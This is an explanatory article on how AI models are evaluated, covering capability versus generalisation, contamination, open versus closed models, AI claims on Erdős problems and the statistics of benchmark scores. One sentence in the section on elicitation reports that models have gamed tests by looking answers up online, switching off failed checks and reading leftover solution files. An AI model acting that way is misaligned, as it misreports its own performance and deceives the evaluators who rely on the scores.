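# Evaluating AI models for how they generalise and for what they can do

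## What a test score can be evidence for

AI evaluation means giving a model a set of tasks, scoring its answers and drawing a conclusion from the score. Most models tested today are large language models, which take in and produce text, and the tasks range from school arithmetic to writing software. Companies, governments and researchers use the results to compare models, to decide whether to release or buy one, and to argue about what models have learned.

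A model's score of 80% on a set of maths problems can be evidence for two different claims. The first is about capability, which is what a model can do on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions, however it does it. A school that wants a homework helper is interested in capability, because it would like to know whether the model will solve about as many of the problems its pupils bring. The second claim is about generalisation, which is success on cases that differ from the training data in stated ways. A researcher may care more about whether the model has learned a way of solving problems that works beyond its training examples, or has simply seen these problems or similar ones before.

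Training data are the examples from which a model learns. For a language model, they are mostly text. A training program feeds this text to the model piece by piece and adjusts the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. When a user types a question, the model combines it with the weights in a long series of calculations, whose intermediate results are called activations. The weights and activations together are the model's internals. Black-box evaluation uses only the model's inputs and outputs, such as a maths problem and the model's answer, and not its internals.

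A benchmark is a standard test given to many models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts: a problem to solve, a fixed dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a scoring rule, and a public ranking. Benchmarks for language models often have no training set, since developers use their own training data.

Even the school needs more than a success rate. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) treats evaluation as a kind of prediction and points out that a success rate alone predicts little. A model that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but both may be poor if the problems were trivially easy. Burden recommends measuring underlying factors, such as the largest maze a system can reliably solve, because these measurements don't change with the mix of easy and hard mazes. Burden reserves the word "capability" for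 these factors. This use is stricter than the one above and requires a theory of what makes an item hard.

### The held-out test

For predicting future performance, machine learning has long had a standard method. Researchers collect items from one source, split them at random, train a model on one part and test it on the rest. The items they keep out of training are held-out items. If $f$ is the trained model, $(x_i, y_i)$ a test item with its correct answer, and $\ell$ a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the error rate on $n$ test items is

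$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

and it serves as an estimate of $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the error rate the model would show over an endless supply of items from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for the estimate: the test items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution (the source, with its particular mix of items), and there are enough of them.

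The argument is the same as for opinion polls. The model is fixed once training has ended, so it has the same unknown chance of failing on each fresh item, and the share of failures approaches that chance as items accumulate. With 500 problems and a score of 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500}$, or about 1.8 percentage points, which puts the true success rate at roughly 76 to 84%. With 100 problems the range widens to about 72 to 88%. This reasoning applies whether $f$ is a neural network, a lookup table or a person guessing, which is why the method spread so widely.

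The estimate also applies only to one trained model, but people often read it as a verdict on the method that produced the model. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) gives the example of a paper reporting that logistic regression "performs well" on a problem after testing a single fitted model. A good result might come from a good method or from a lucky training set, and Luo and Barber prove that judging the method by running it as a black box takes far more data than judging the one model.

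The estimate also applies to only one source of problems, and sources are hard to reproduce. ImageNet is a benchmark of labelled photographs on which image-recognition systems competed through the 2010s. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set in 2019, following the original collection procedure, well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount. The models' ranking hardly changed. Recht's group attributed the drop to small, unintended differences in how they gathered the pictures. Since even a careful copy of a test can change scores this much, the school should not expect the 80% to carry over to its pupils' problems unless those problems resemble the test's.

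### Models that train on the internet

Developers of language models collect as much text from the web as they can. The web also contains benchmarks, often with the answers, along with discussions of them and copies of the exams their questions came from. Moritz Hardt concludes in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that evaluators neither know nor control what a model saw in training. Access to the model's weights does not help much. *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* (2025) notes that most open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, learned from public web text, but outsiders do not know exactly which text.

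The first assumption to fail is that the test items are independent of the model. Suppose 300 of the 500 maths problems were in the training data, and the model gets all 300 right because it has stored the answers. An overall score of 80% means 400 correct answers, so the model solved only 100 of the 200 problems it had never met. Its rate on new problems is 50%, but a reader who sees only the 80% can't work that out. The presence of test material in training data is called contamination, and only a search of the data can show how much of it real training sets contain.

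An evaluator can partly fix this by writing new problems after the developer has finished training. If the new problems are a fair sample from some source, the polling argument applies again in full, because it doesn't depend on the model having learned from that source or trained for that task. A fresh test can therefore answer the school's question, but it helps the researcher much less, because new problems may still be near copies of old ones.

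Developers can prepare a model for a test without ever seeing the test. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, Goel, writing as shash42, argues that keeping exact questions and answers out of training no longer protects a benchmark, because a developer with money and some ingenuity can produce similar training data from a description of the kind of question. Hardt compares the result to a weaker student who outscores a stronger one by preparing harder for the exam. Such preparation may be welcome to the school if its pupils ask the kind of questions the model was prepared for, but it spoils any comparison of what two models learned in general. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) goes further and attributes the present inadequacy of evaluation as a whole to the breakdown of the old train-and-test arrangement.

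### What counts as a different case

In a held-out test, a model generalises if it gets new items right when they come from the same source as its training items. People who ask whether a language model "really generalises" usually mean more than that, but they don't always mean the same thing. The table uses the example of a model trained only on sums of two numbers below 1,000, written in digits, and on separate multiplication exercises.

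| What is new | Example of a test item |
|---|---|
| The item | 412 + 305, where this pair never came up in training |
| The wording | "Put 412 apples with 305 apples. How many are there?" |
| The length or difficulty | 412,907 + 305,118 |
| The combination | (412 + 305) × 6 |
| The task | Find the mistake in another person's addition |

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, produced the most complete classification of these differences from a review of 449 papers and 619 experiments on language-processing systems. They sort studies by motive, type of generalisation, the kind of difference between training and test data, the source of that difference, and the stage of training at which it enters. They distinguish six types of generalisation. Compositional generalisation means recombining familiar elements, as in the table's fourth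 row, and generalisation across tasks matches the fifth. Three more types cover new grammatical structures, new languages and new domains, such as a shift from government documents to telephone calls. The sixth, robustness, concerns whether a model relies on accidental patterns in its training data. For instance, in some datasets used to test whether models can tell if one sentence contradicts another, a negation in the second sentence was strongly associated with contradiction, so models could score well by detecting the negation without comparing the sentences.

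New wording fits best under robustness. Length has no type of its own in the scheme. Hupkes and colleagues treat it as a property that experimenters can use to split the data, training on short sentences and testing on long ones. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a study of models that write out their reasoning step by step, divides the field differently, into task, length and format.

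These distinctions matter because success at one kind of novelty may not come with success at others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained models further on 128 examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others. The largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 96.1% on the dataset it had trained on, 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. They also followed each model through training and checked whether better-than-expected results on one outside dataset went with better-than-expected results on another. The correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and the pattern varied between models. The models are small and old by present standards and the study covers only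 one task, so its figures should not be applied to current systems. However, the results show that success on one unfamiliar test is not enough to conclude that a model generalises.

Researchers call a test in-distribution when its items come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. Formally, out-of-distribution means that the probabilities of inputs and answers differ between the training and test data. Either label has meaning only relative to particular training data. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the experimenters trained a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that they expected to contain no typing errors, then put typing errors into the test stories. Misspellings were new to that model, but a model trained on web forums would have seen millions of them, so the same test would be in-distribution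 for it.

Many published tests skip this step. Hupkes and colleagues use the category "assumed shift" for studies in which researchers assumed, without checking, that test and training data differ, in some cases because the developer had not released the training data. At *GenBench* (2023), a workshop on generalisation, Anna Rogers argued that if "emergent properties" means things a model does without explicit training for them, nobody had yet established that any existed, and the field had no method for doing so. Her judgement was based on the evidence available in 2023, but a claim that a newer model can do something novel should still come with some account of what the model had already seen. Published training data make that account easier to give, though it is still laborious. Boglioni and colleagues used one model family, OLMo 2, whose training data are open, and found the collection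 too large for them to check directly for their test sets.

Goel proposes treating generalisation as a continuous spectrum rather than something a model has or lacks. The question is then how far a model can extrapolate correctly from what it has seen, and the answer depends on how distant the new case is and how heavily the developer optimised for cases near it. This seems right, and it explains why two people can disagree about the same model when one has in mind a rephrased question and the other a new kind of mathematics. But "how far" suggests a single scale, and the results on language inference count against that. It is safer to name both the kind of difference and its degree, such as sums twice as long as any in training.

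### Two programs that add

A small example shows how much capability and generalisation can differ even when the held-out test works as it should. The training data is ten million sums, each of two whole numbers picked at random from 0 to 999. One program stores every training sum in a table and looks up the answers. The other adds column by column from the right, carrying where needed.

There are a million possible pairs. The chance that ten million draws miss any given pair is about $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000, so the table lacks only about 45 entries. If we test both programs on 1,000 new random draws from the same range, the column program will get them all right, and the table has about a 96% chance of doing the same. The test meets all three conditions, and it supports the correct prediction that the two programs will do equally well on future sums of this kind. A shopkeeper whose prices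 stay below 1,000 has no reason to prefer either program.

If both numbers are then drawn from 1,000 to 9,999, the column program still scores 100%, but the table scores 0% because it has no entries for them. If the numbers are drawn from 0 to 9,999, both fall below 1,000 about once in a hundred draws, so the table scores about 1%.

The table passed the original test because pairs drawn independently can repeat pairs in the training data. It would have failed if the evaluator had deliberately kept 1,000 particular pairs out of the training data and tested it on those. A third program, which adds by columns but can handle only three of them, would get every withheld pair right and still fail on four-digit numbers. Each added test rules out some programs but not others, and how far a finite set of tests can narrow the possibilities is itself a mathematical question. In this case, reading the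 code would identify the programs within a minute, since one is a list of a million entries and another is a dozen lines long. An evaluator can't do the same with a neural network, because it has weights instead of code of this kind.

Real networks show the same separation. In *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. The experimenters then gave the models openings that already broke the ordering rule, which the training data never do, and checked whether the completed strings still had matching counts. A model trained in the ordinary way matched the counts for 43.7% of these openings. Two others, one given a helpful extra training signal and the other a harmful one, had very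 different rates. All three had the lowest possible loss (average prediction penalty) on the ordinary test. That test could hardly have distinguished them, because an opening that never occurs in the test data adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model does with it.

The training data can affect whether a model learns an abstract rule or relies on associations between particular tokens (the units of text a model reads) and their roles in the rule. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on a task with abstract rules and varied how consistently particular tokens appeared in particular roles. The test reversed these pairings, so a model that relied on them would answer wrongly, while one that had learned the rule would be unaffected. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and fully consistent pairings failed the reversed test.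 Models trained with a larger vocabulary passed it, however consistent the pairings had been.

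## Choosing the claim and the access it requires

An evaluator should write down the claim before choosing a test, because the claim determines how much the evaluator has to know about the model. To show that a model once solved a certain problem, the evaluator needs only the model's answer and a way to check it. Showing that the model can solve such problems because of certain training examples may require training another model without them. The table ranks the common kinds of claim by strength.

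| Claim | Example | Access that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| It did this once | The model solved this geometry problem on 3 March | The answer and a way to check it |
| It does this at a given rate | It solves about 80% of problems like these | Inputs and outputs on a fair sample of new problems, from a version that stays the same |
| It does this better than another model | It solves more of them than model B | The same for both models, under the same conditions |
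| It will do this on new kinds of task | It also solves problems twice as long as any in its training data | Inputs and outputs, plus knowledge of the training data |
| It does this by a certain method | It adds column by column and does not look up stored sums | Usually the internals |
| It does this because of certain training | It can add because it trained on worked sums | The training data and the means to train again with changes |

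A claim that a model succeeded once stays true even if the model later changes. A claim about how often it succeeds is a prediction, so the evaluator has to test the same model that people will be using later. To claim that a kind of task is new to a model, the evaluator needs to know what the model trained on, or at least have a good reason to think that such tasks were absent. Claims about how a model reaches its answers usually require evidence beyond the answers themselves, since the lookup table and the column-adding program described earlier did equally well on the ordinary test. Some researchers think that well-designed behavioural tests can be enough even for these claims.

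The order is only rough. A comparison asserts more than a rate because it concerns two models, but it can still hold on a new test when the rates change. When Recht's group built a new test set for ImageNet, the models' scores fell but their ranking hardly changed.

Everyday wording hides these differences. "The model can do university chemistry" might mean that it passes most current exams, or that it would handle chemistry unlike any in its training data. If an evaluator tests the first claim but reports the second, testing the first more carefully won't fix the error.

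### What outsiders can learn from a closed model

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, work out which claims an outsider can support with each kind of access. They define a closed model as a service that takes in text, processes it in hidden ways and returns text, such as ChatGPT in a browser. With an open-weight model, a user can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next token. They describe three problems with closed models.

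The versioning problem is that a product can change while its name stays the same. When researchers tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognised prime numbers, scores differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison. A provider could solve the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping it available and giving some assurance that it had not changed. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all of this. They advise researchers to report at least the version and the date, so that readers know when not to expect the same behaviour. Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model's files, although differences in hardware and software may still alter its output.

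The credit assignment problem arises because a chat product contains more than a language model. The company may put hidden instructions before the user's question, add a web search, filter the answer, or use an undisclosed rule for choosing among likely next tokens. Michaelov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Schick and colleagues in which a system with a calculator did better at arithmetic than the language model inside it. Someone who saw only the answers could have credited the language model with the improvement. Outsiders can test the product as a whole, but they can't reliably tell why it does better than another product. With open weights, they can run the language model by itself.

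The information restriction problem is that some questions about a model can't be answered from its text alone. Suppose a story says that Marissa forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would be an unusual choice but would work, while water would not. A researcher can test whether a model's text is consistent with the physical world by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "leaves" and "water". Neither word is likely to be the model's top choice, so the researcher couldn't find this out by reading its answer.

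Asking a model questions is a poor substitute for measuring the probabilities it computes. Researchers can test a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and a slightly altered, incorrect one. Asking it which sentence is correct also tests how well it answers questions about language, and earlier studies suggest that this favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Similarly, if a doctor asks a model how sure it is of a diagnosis, the number it gives may not match the probability it computed.

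Michaelov and colleagues reach the following verdicts.

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system did something once | Enough | Enough |
| Produce solutions that someone can check | Enough | Enough |
| Measure what a model does | Only after solving the versioning problem | Enough |
| Compare models | Only after solving versioning and credit assignment | Enough |
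| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only after solving all three problems | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from internals | Not enough | Sometimes enough, but may need training data or code |

Open weights are enough for measurement, although Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that unknown contamination can still distort the score.

### When weights are not enough

An evaluator may need the training data, checkpoints or repeated training runs to support claims about new kinds of task and about the effects of training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open-data models, shows how checkpoints can help. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 23.5 on a group of maths tests after ordinary training on 5.9 trillion tokens. A second stage of only about 0.1 trillion tokens raised this to 59.8, and a third stage, on longer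 texts, lowered it to 54.4. The developers had given extra weight to science and maths in the data, so the timing suggests that the second stage's data contributed a lot to the gain. Finding out which of those data mattered would require training the model again with some of them left out.

Training involves random choices, such as the weights a model starts with, so a skill that appears in one run may not appear in the next. Repeated runs help show whether a result was due to chance. A claim that some kind of data produces a skill is a claim about a training method, and Luo and Barber showed that such claims take far more evidence than claims about one trained model. Pythia, a set of 16 models that the non-profit EleutherAI released in 2023, is well suited to testing them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that all 16 models trained on the same public data in the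 same order, and that EleutherAI also published checkpoints. A later extension, PolyPythias, covers fifty training runs.

Evaluators can also use several more recent open-data families. Michaelov and colleagues name OLMo and SmolLM alongside Pythia. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose training datasets can all be downloaded. The chip company AMD has released Instella-MoE, with 16 billion parameters, and promises checkpoints from every major stage of training, along with the data mixtures and code (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026).

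A model can qualify as open source even if outsiders cannot search all its training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained mostly on open data but also on one commercially licensed collection. Soofi S meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, which allows training data that the developer documents but cannot share. An evaluator who searched only the open data could not show that a task was absent from training, because it might be in the licensed collection.

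### How strict to be about closed models

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models, as companies now offer them, are generally unsuitable for research that measures, compares or explains models. They want reviewers to treat a paper's failure to address the problems with closed models as grounds for rejection. This is much stricter than common practice. The surveys they cite found that researchers often use closed models and that this use is growing in many fields.

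One objection is that only closed models reach the frontier. Xu and colleagues, who build open models, agree that companies offer the most capable models only through their own interfaces, and that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. Michaelov and colleagues reply that a closed model's reported lead is itself a comparison, which nobody should accept without evidence that the versioning and credit assignment problems did not affect it. This is a good answer to a researcher who could use any capable model and picks the closed one for its scores. It is less help to someone who wants to know what the strongest systems can do, since they can't learn that by testing a weaker model. Michaelov and colleagues do accept a closed model's result as proof that some system can reach a given level, and as a standard for judging open models.

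Another objection is that running a large model takes expensive hardware and some expertise. Michaelov and colleagues point out that companies now host open-weight models cheaply, and that two publicly backed services, one American and one European, give researchers free access to the internals of widely used models. They add that a cheap study teaches little if its conclusions are unreliable. But hosting brings back a little of the original difficulty, because the researcher has to trust the host about the software and numerical precision it uses.

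The deployed product is the right thing to study for some questions, as Michaelov and colleagues accept. A researcher who wants to know how people respond to a chatbot, or whether it produces harmful answers, should usually test the version that people use, with its hidden instructions and filters in place. The same applies to the school from the previous section, which will buy the whole product and so doesn't need to separate the language model from the calculator.

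The strict verdict therefore suits research whose findings are meant to hold for years or are attributed to the language model itself. It is too strict for a buyer, who needs a rate to hold only until the next decision and can repeat a short test whenever the product changes. The buyer should still record the date and version with the score.

### A proof of an open problem

A single result in mathematics can support several claims. Suppose a company announces that its model has proved an open conjecture. If the proof is written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, a computer can check every step. A successful check and a record of the run together establish that the system produced a correct proof. This claim does not depend on the training data, because a memorised proof would still be correct. The further claim that the proof is new depends on what other people have published, which a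 proof checker does not examine.

This distinction caused a public dispute in October 2025. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects more than a thousand problems left by Paul Erdős on a website that marks each as open or solved. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes a post in which Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said GPT-5 Pro had "solved" Problem 339 by discovering that someone else had solved it twenty years earlier. The Decoder quotes a post that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote soon afterwards, saying that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". All ten solutions were already in print, and Weil deleted his post after Bloom objected.

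GPT-5 had "found" the solutions in the sense of locating them, not devising them. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke had asked the model to search for published solutions, and it did this well. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), they explain that "open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a solution without finding one. GPT-5 found the answer to Problem 1043 in a side comment in a 1961 paper, which relied on an earlier paper in German. Some of the criticism was wrong in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had presented scraped answers as its own, but Sawhney and Sellke report that it gave references.

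In a more troubling case from the same collection, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years, and after several failed attempts it gave an elegant proof. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years before. GPT-5 had not mentioned him, and two experts in the field had not recognised the argument.

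Two months later, hobbyists made a similar mistake. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto posted an AI proof of Problem 333. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved before any human. Within hours, another user pointed to an earlier solution in a 1977 paper by Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran a research agent at Google DeepMind on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open, and mathematicians graded 200 candidate solutions as right or wrong. The mathematicians judged 63 technically correct, but 50 of those addressed a misread or misstated version of the problem. Of the remaining 13, eight already had published solutions. The agent had identified five of these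 itself, and it had worked out its own proofs for the other three before human checkers found earlier ones. During the checking, the count of seemingly new solutions fell from nine to five, each time because of earlier work in the literature rather than a mathematical error.

For the three rediscovered proofs, Feng and colleagues read through the agent's reasoning and saw no sign that it had copied the published solution. But they could not rule out that the model had absorbed the solution during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". They describe their count of new solutions as an upper bound. A wider tally also gives reason for caution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts entries in a public wiki on AI and the Erdős problems, with data to the end of June 2026. About 60 solutions had little human involvement and no known precedent. For about 25 more, comparable work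 was found only afterwards, so nearly three in ten of the solutions that had no known precedent at the time turned out to have one.

AI systems have nonetheless solved some of the problems first. In January 2026 Barreto announced a proof of Problem 728, which Harmonic's system Aristotle had formalised in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum member with a record of finding earlier solutions to such problems searched for one and found none. That doesn't prove that none exists, but it is stronger evidence than a search by someone without that record. The ideas were less new than the answer. Barreto, also one of Feng's co-authors, has stressed that the argument closely follows earlier human ones.

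The solution of the unit distance problem in May 2026 was far more important. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$, as $n^{1+o(1)}$. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arbitrarily large sets of points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs, for a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof and traced where its ideas came from. The construction uses number fields, number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. Mathematicians already had the infinite sequences of fields it needs, and one counting step resembles earlier work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. One new idea was to let the fields grow more complex without limit, whereas a person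 generalising Erdős's original construction would naturally have stayed within one field.

The nine mathematicians could establish all this from the text of the proof and their knowledge of the literature, without access to the model. Their work is also relevant to generalisation. If nobody had solved a problem when a model's training data were collected, the model cannot have memorised a published solution, and evaluators can conclude this even if the developer never releases the data. The model may still have trained on most of the ideas in its solution. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to a known method, and that experts may need a long time to tell whether this has happened.

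A single proof, however original, doesn't show how often a model succeeds. In a 2026 lecture, Terence Tao complained that companies announce their successes in AI mathematics and leave out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom responded by choosing 68 open conjectures in advance and giving five closed models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none.

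Astra's two successes against none are weak evidence that it is better than any particular rival. If two models were equally good, both successes would go to Astra about a quarter of the time. The extra attempts that Adamczewski and Bloom made with Astra are stronger evidence. Astra resolved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, under somewhat varied settings and for less than $300 each time. Every other model had failed at both. Anyone can recheck the proofs, but repeating the comparison would require the same pre-release version of Astra.

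## Measuring capability from inputs and outputs

Even when inputs and outputs are enough to support a claim, the evaluator has to make a series of choices, and a careless choice can change the score by more than the gap between two competing models. Public bodies have begun to publish advice on these choices. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

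For the school that wants a homework helper, the procedure could go like this:

1. Define the tasks and the conditions of use. The school wants to know how often the product solves the maths problems that its pupils bring home, typed in their own words, with one attempt each.
2. Sample the items. Staff list all the problems that teachers set this term and draw 550 at random. They put 50 aside for practice.
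3. Choose the harness and the budget. The harness is the set of prompts, tools and software through which a model takes a test, also called a scaffold. The budget limits the time, money or text that the model may use on each problem.
4. Make a serious effort to get good performance. Staff try different instructions on the 50 practice problems and keep the best ones.
5. Run the other 500 problems several times each, in fresh conversations, because a model's answers vary.
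6. Score the answers against a key, and have a teacher re-mark a sample.
7. Compute the uncertainty.
8. Report the score with the date, the version, the provider, the instructions, the budget, the number of runs and any problems left out.

Step 4 is called elicitation. How far to take it depends on the claim. The school should use only instructions that its pupils would use, since a score that depends on an expert's prompt would mislead it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone write malicious software should go much further, because a determined user will try more than the default settings. When evaluators compare models, the International Network wants them to score every model's answers in the same way, but it lets the prompts differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

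Elicitation can also inflate a score. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty prompts on the same 100 items, and with every prompt the model has an even chance on each item. The scores will scatter around 50% with a standard error of 5 points, and the best of the twenty will be about 59% by luck. The International Network calls tuning on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On a small test of 500 problems, this leaves only 100 to 150 for the final score, so a result of 80% has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the school's practice set of 50 is a reasonable compromise.

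A model's score depends on how repeated attempts are counted, which readers easily miss. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each of five independent attempts. Its average score is 30%. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. The chance that at least three succeed is 16%, and the chance that all five do is about 0.2%. A mathematician who can check proofs by computer may care about the 83%, since she can easily discard wrong attempts. A pupil who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one needs a high average, and preferably the right answer every time.

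The evaluator also has to read some of the transcripts, because models have earned high scores by looking up answers online, switching off checks their code failed, and finding solution files left in the test environment. When a second language model does the marking, the International Network asks evaluators to compare its marks with human ones on a representative sample.

### Error bars

If the model solves 400 of the 500 problems in a single run, its score is 80%, and the standard error of 1.8 points calculated earlier gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.5 points (1.96 standard errors).

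Suppose a second model solves 380 of the same problems, or 76%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.79^2 + 1.91^2}$, or 2.6 points. The interval for the 4-point lead then runs from about −1 to 9 points, so the second model could be the better one. But both models were tested on the same problems, and a problem that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so it is better to take the difference on each problem, $d_i$. This is 1 if only the first model solves the problem, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the lead is the standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt{500}$.

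Suppose the first model alone solves 35 problems, the rival alone solves 15, and both get the same result on the other 450. The standard error falls to 1.4 points and the interval narrows to between 1.3 and 6.7 points, so the lead is probably real. This improvement requires no further testing, provided someone kept the results for each problem and not only the totals.

Related items increase the margin of error. If the 500 problems come as 100 worksheets of five, and a model that misreads a worksheet tends to get several of its problems wrong, the 500 answers provide less information than answers to 500 unrelated problems would. With $m$ items in each group and a correlation of $\rho$ between results in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. For groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is $\sqrt{3}$, so the margin widens from 3.5 points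 to 6.1, the same as for a test of about 167 independent problems.

The score from repeated runs can estimate either of two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Benchmark accuracy is a model's success rate on the items in the test itself. Generalized accuracy is its success rate on all the items that could have been in the test, of which the test items are a sample. Despite its name, generalized accuracy covers only more items of the same kind, not longer problems or new tasks.

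Suppose the model always solves 350 of the 500 problems and solves each of the other 150 a third of the time, which again averages 80%. The variance in solve rate between problems is $\sigma_b^2 = 0.093$, and the average variance between runs of the same problem is $\sigma_w^2 = 0.067$. With $K$ runs of each of $n$ problems, the squared standard error is $\sigma_w^2/(nK)$ for benchmark accuracy and $(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/K)/n$ for generalized accuracy.

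| Runs of each problem | 95% margin for these 500 problems | 95% margin for all problems like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.3 points | ±3.5 points |
| 10 | ±0.7 points | ±2.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.7 points |

The school cares about the right-hand column, because its pupils will bring other problems. After the first few runs, it should spend its money on more problems. The usual formula gives 3.5 points whichever quantity the evaluator is estimating, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark while the evidence is too weak to separate them on the wider set of questions.

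Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields. In its simplest form, it assumes that the log-odds of a right answer equal the model's ability minus the item's difficulty, and that the difficulties come from a common distribution. They applied this kind of model to 22 language models on three benchmarks and got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but the method requires extra assumptions that an evaluator has to check. The analysis also showed that chemistry was the hardest subject for the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. In another benchmark, models averaged about 83% on questions about tables and also on questions about logical fallacies. Their answers to any one table question were more consistent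 from run to run, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. A user who could find out which table questions a model gets wrong could avoid them. Errors on the fallacy questions would be harder to avoid because more of them come and go between runs.

### How much the settings matter

These intervals cover chance in the choice of items and in the model's answers, but not the evaluator's decisions about how to run the test. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, compared four public software libraries that administer GPQA-Diamond. Each worded the prompt differently, and their default temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses each token, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so a score near 77% has a margin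 of about 6 points. Epoch AI found similar variation when it repeated a single setup, and did not consider the differences between setups statistically significant.

The harness matters much more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to solve 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. A larger sample would not have reduced these gaps, because they come from giving the model different tools and instructions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company has since dropped the benchmark because of contamination, but the point about harnesses still holds.

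Recent models still show the effect. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The blogger thezvi quotes these results from the test's makers in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The right harness depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Epoch AI says a simple standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but evaluators need the leading products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to find out what the best systems can do. Tailoring a harness to each model could also tailor it to the test.

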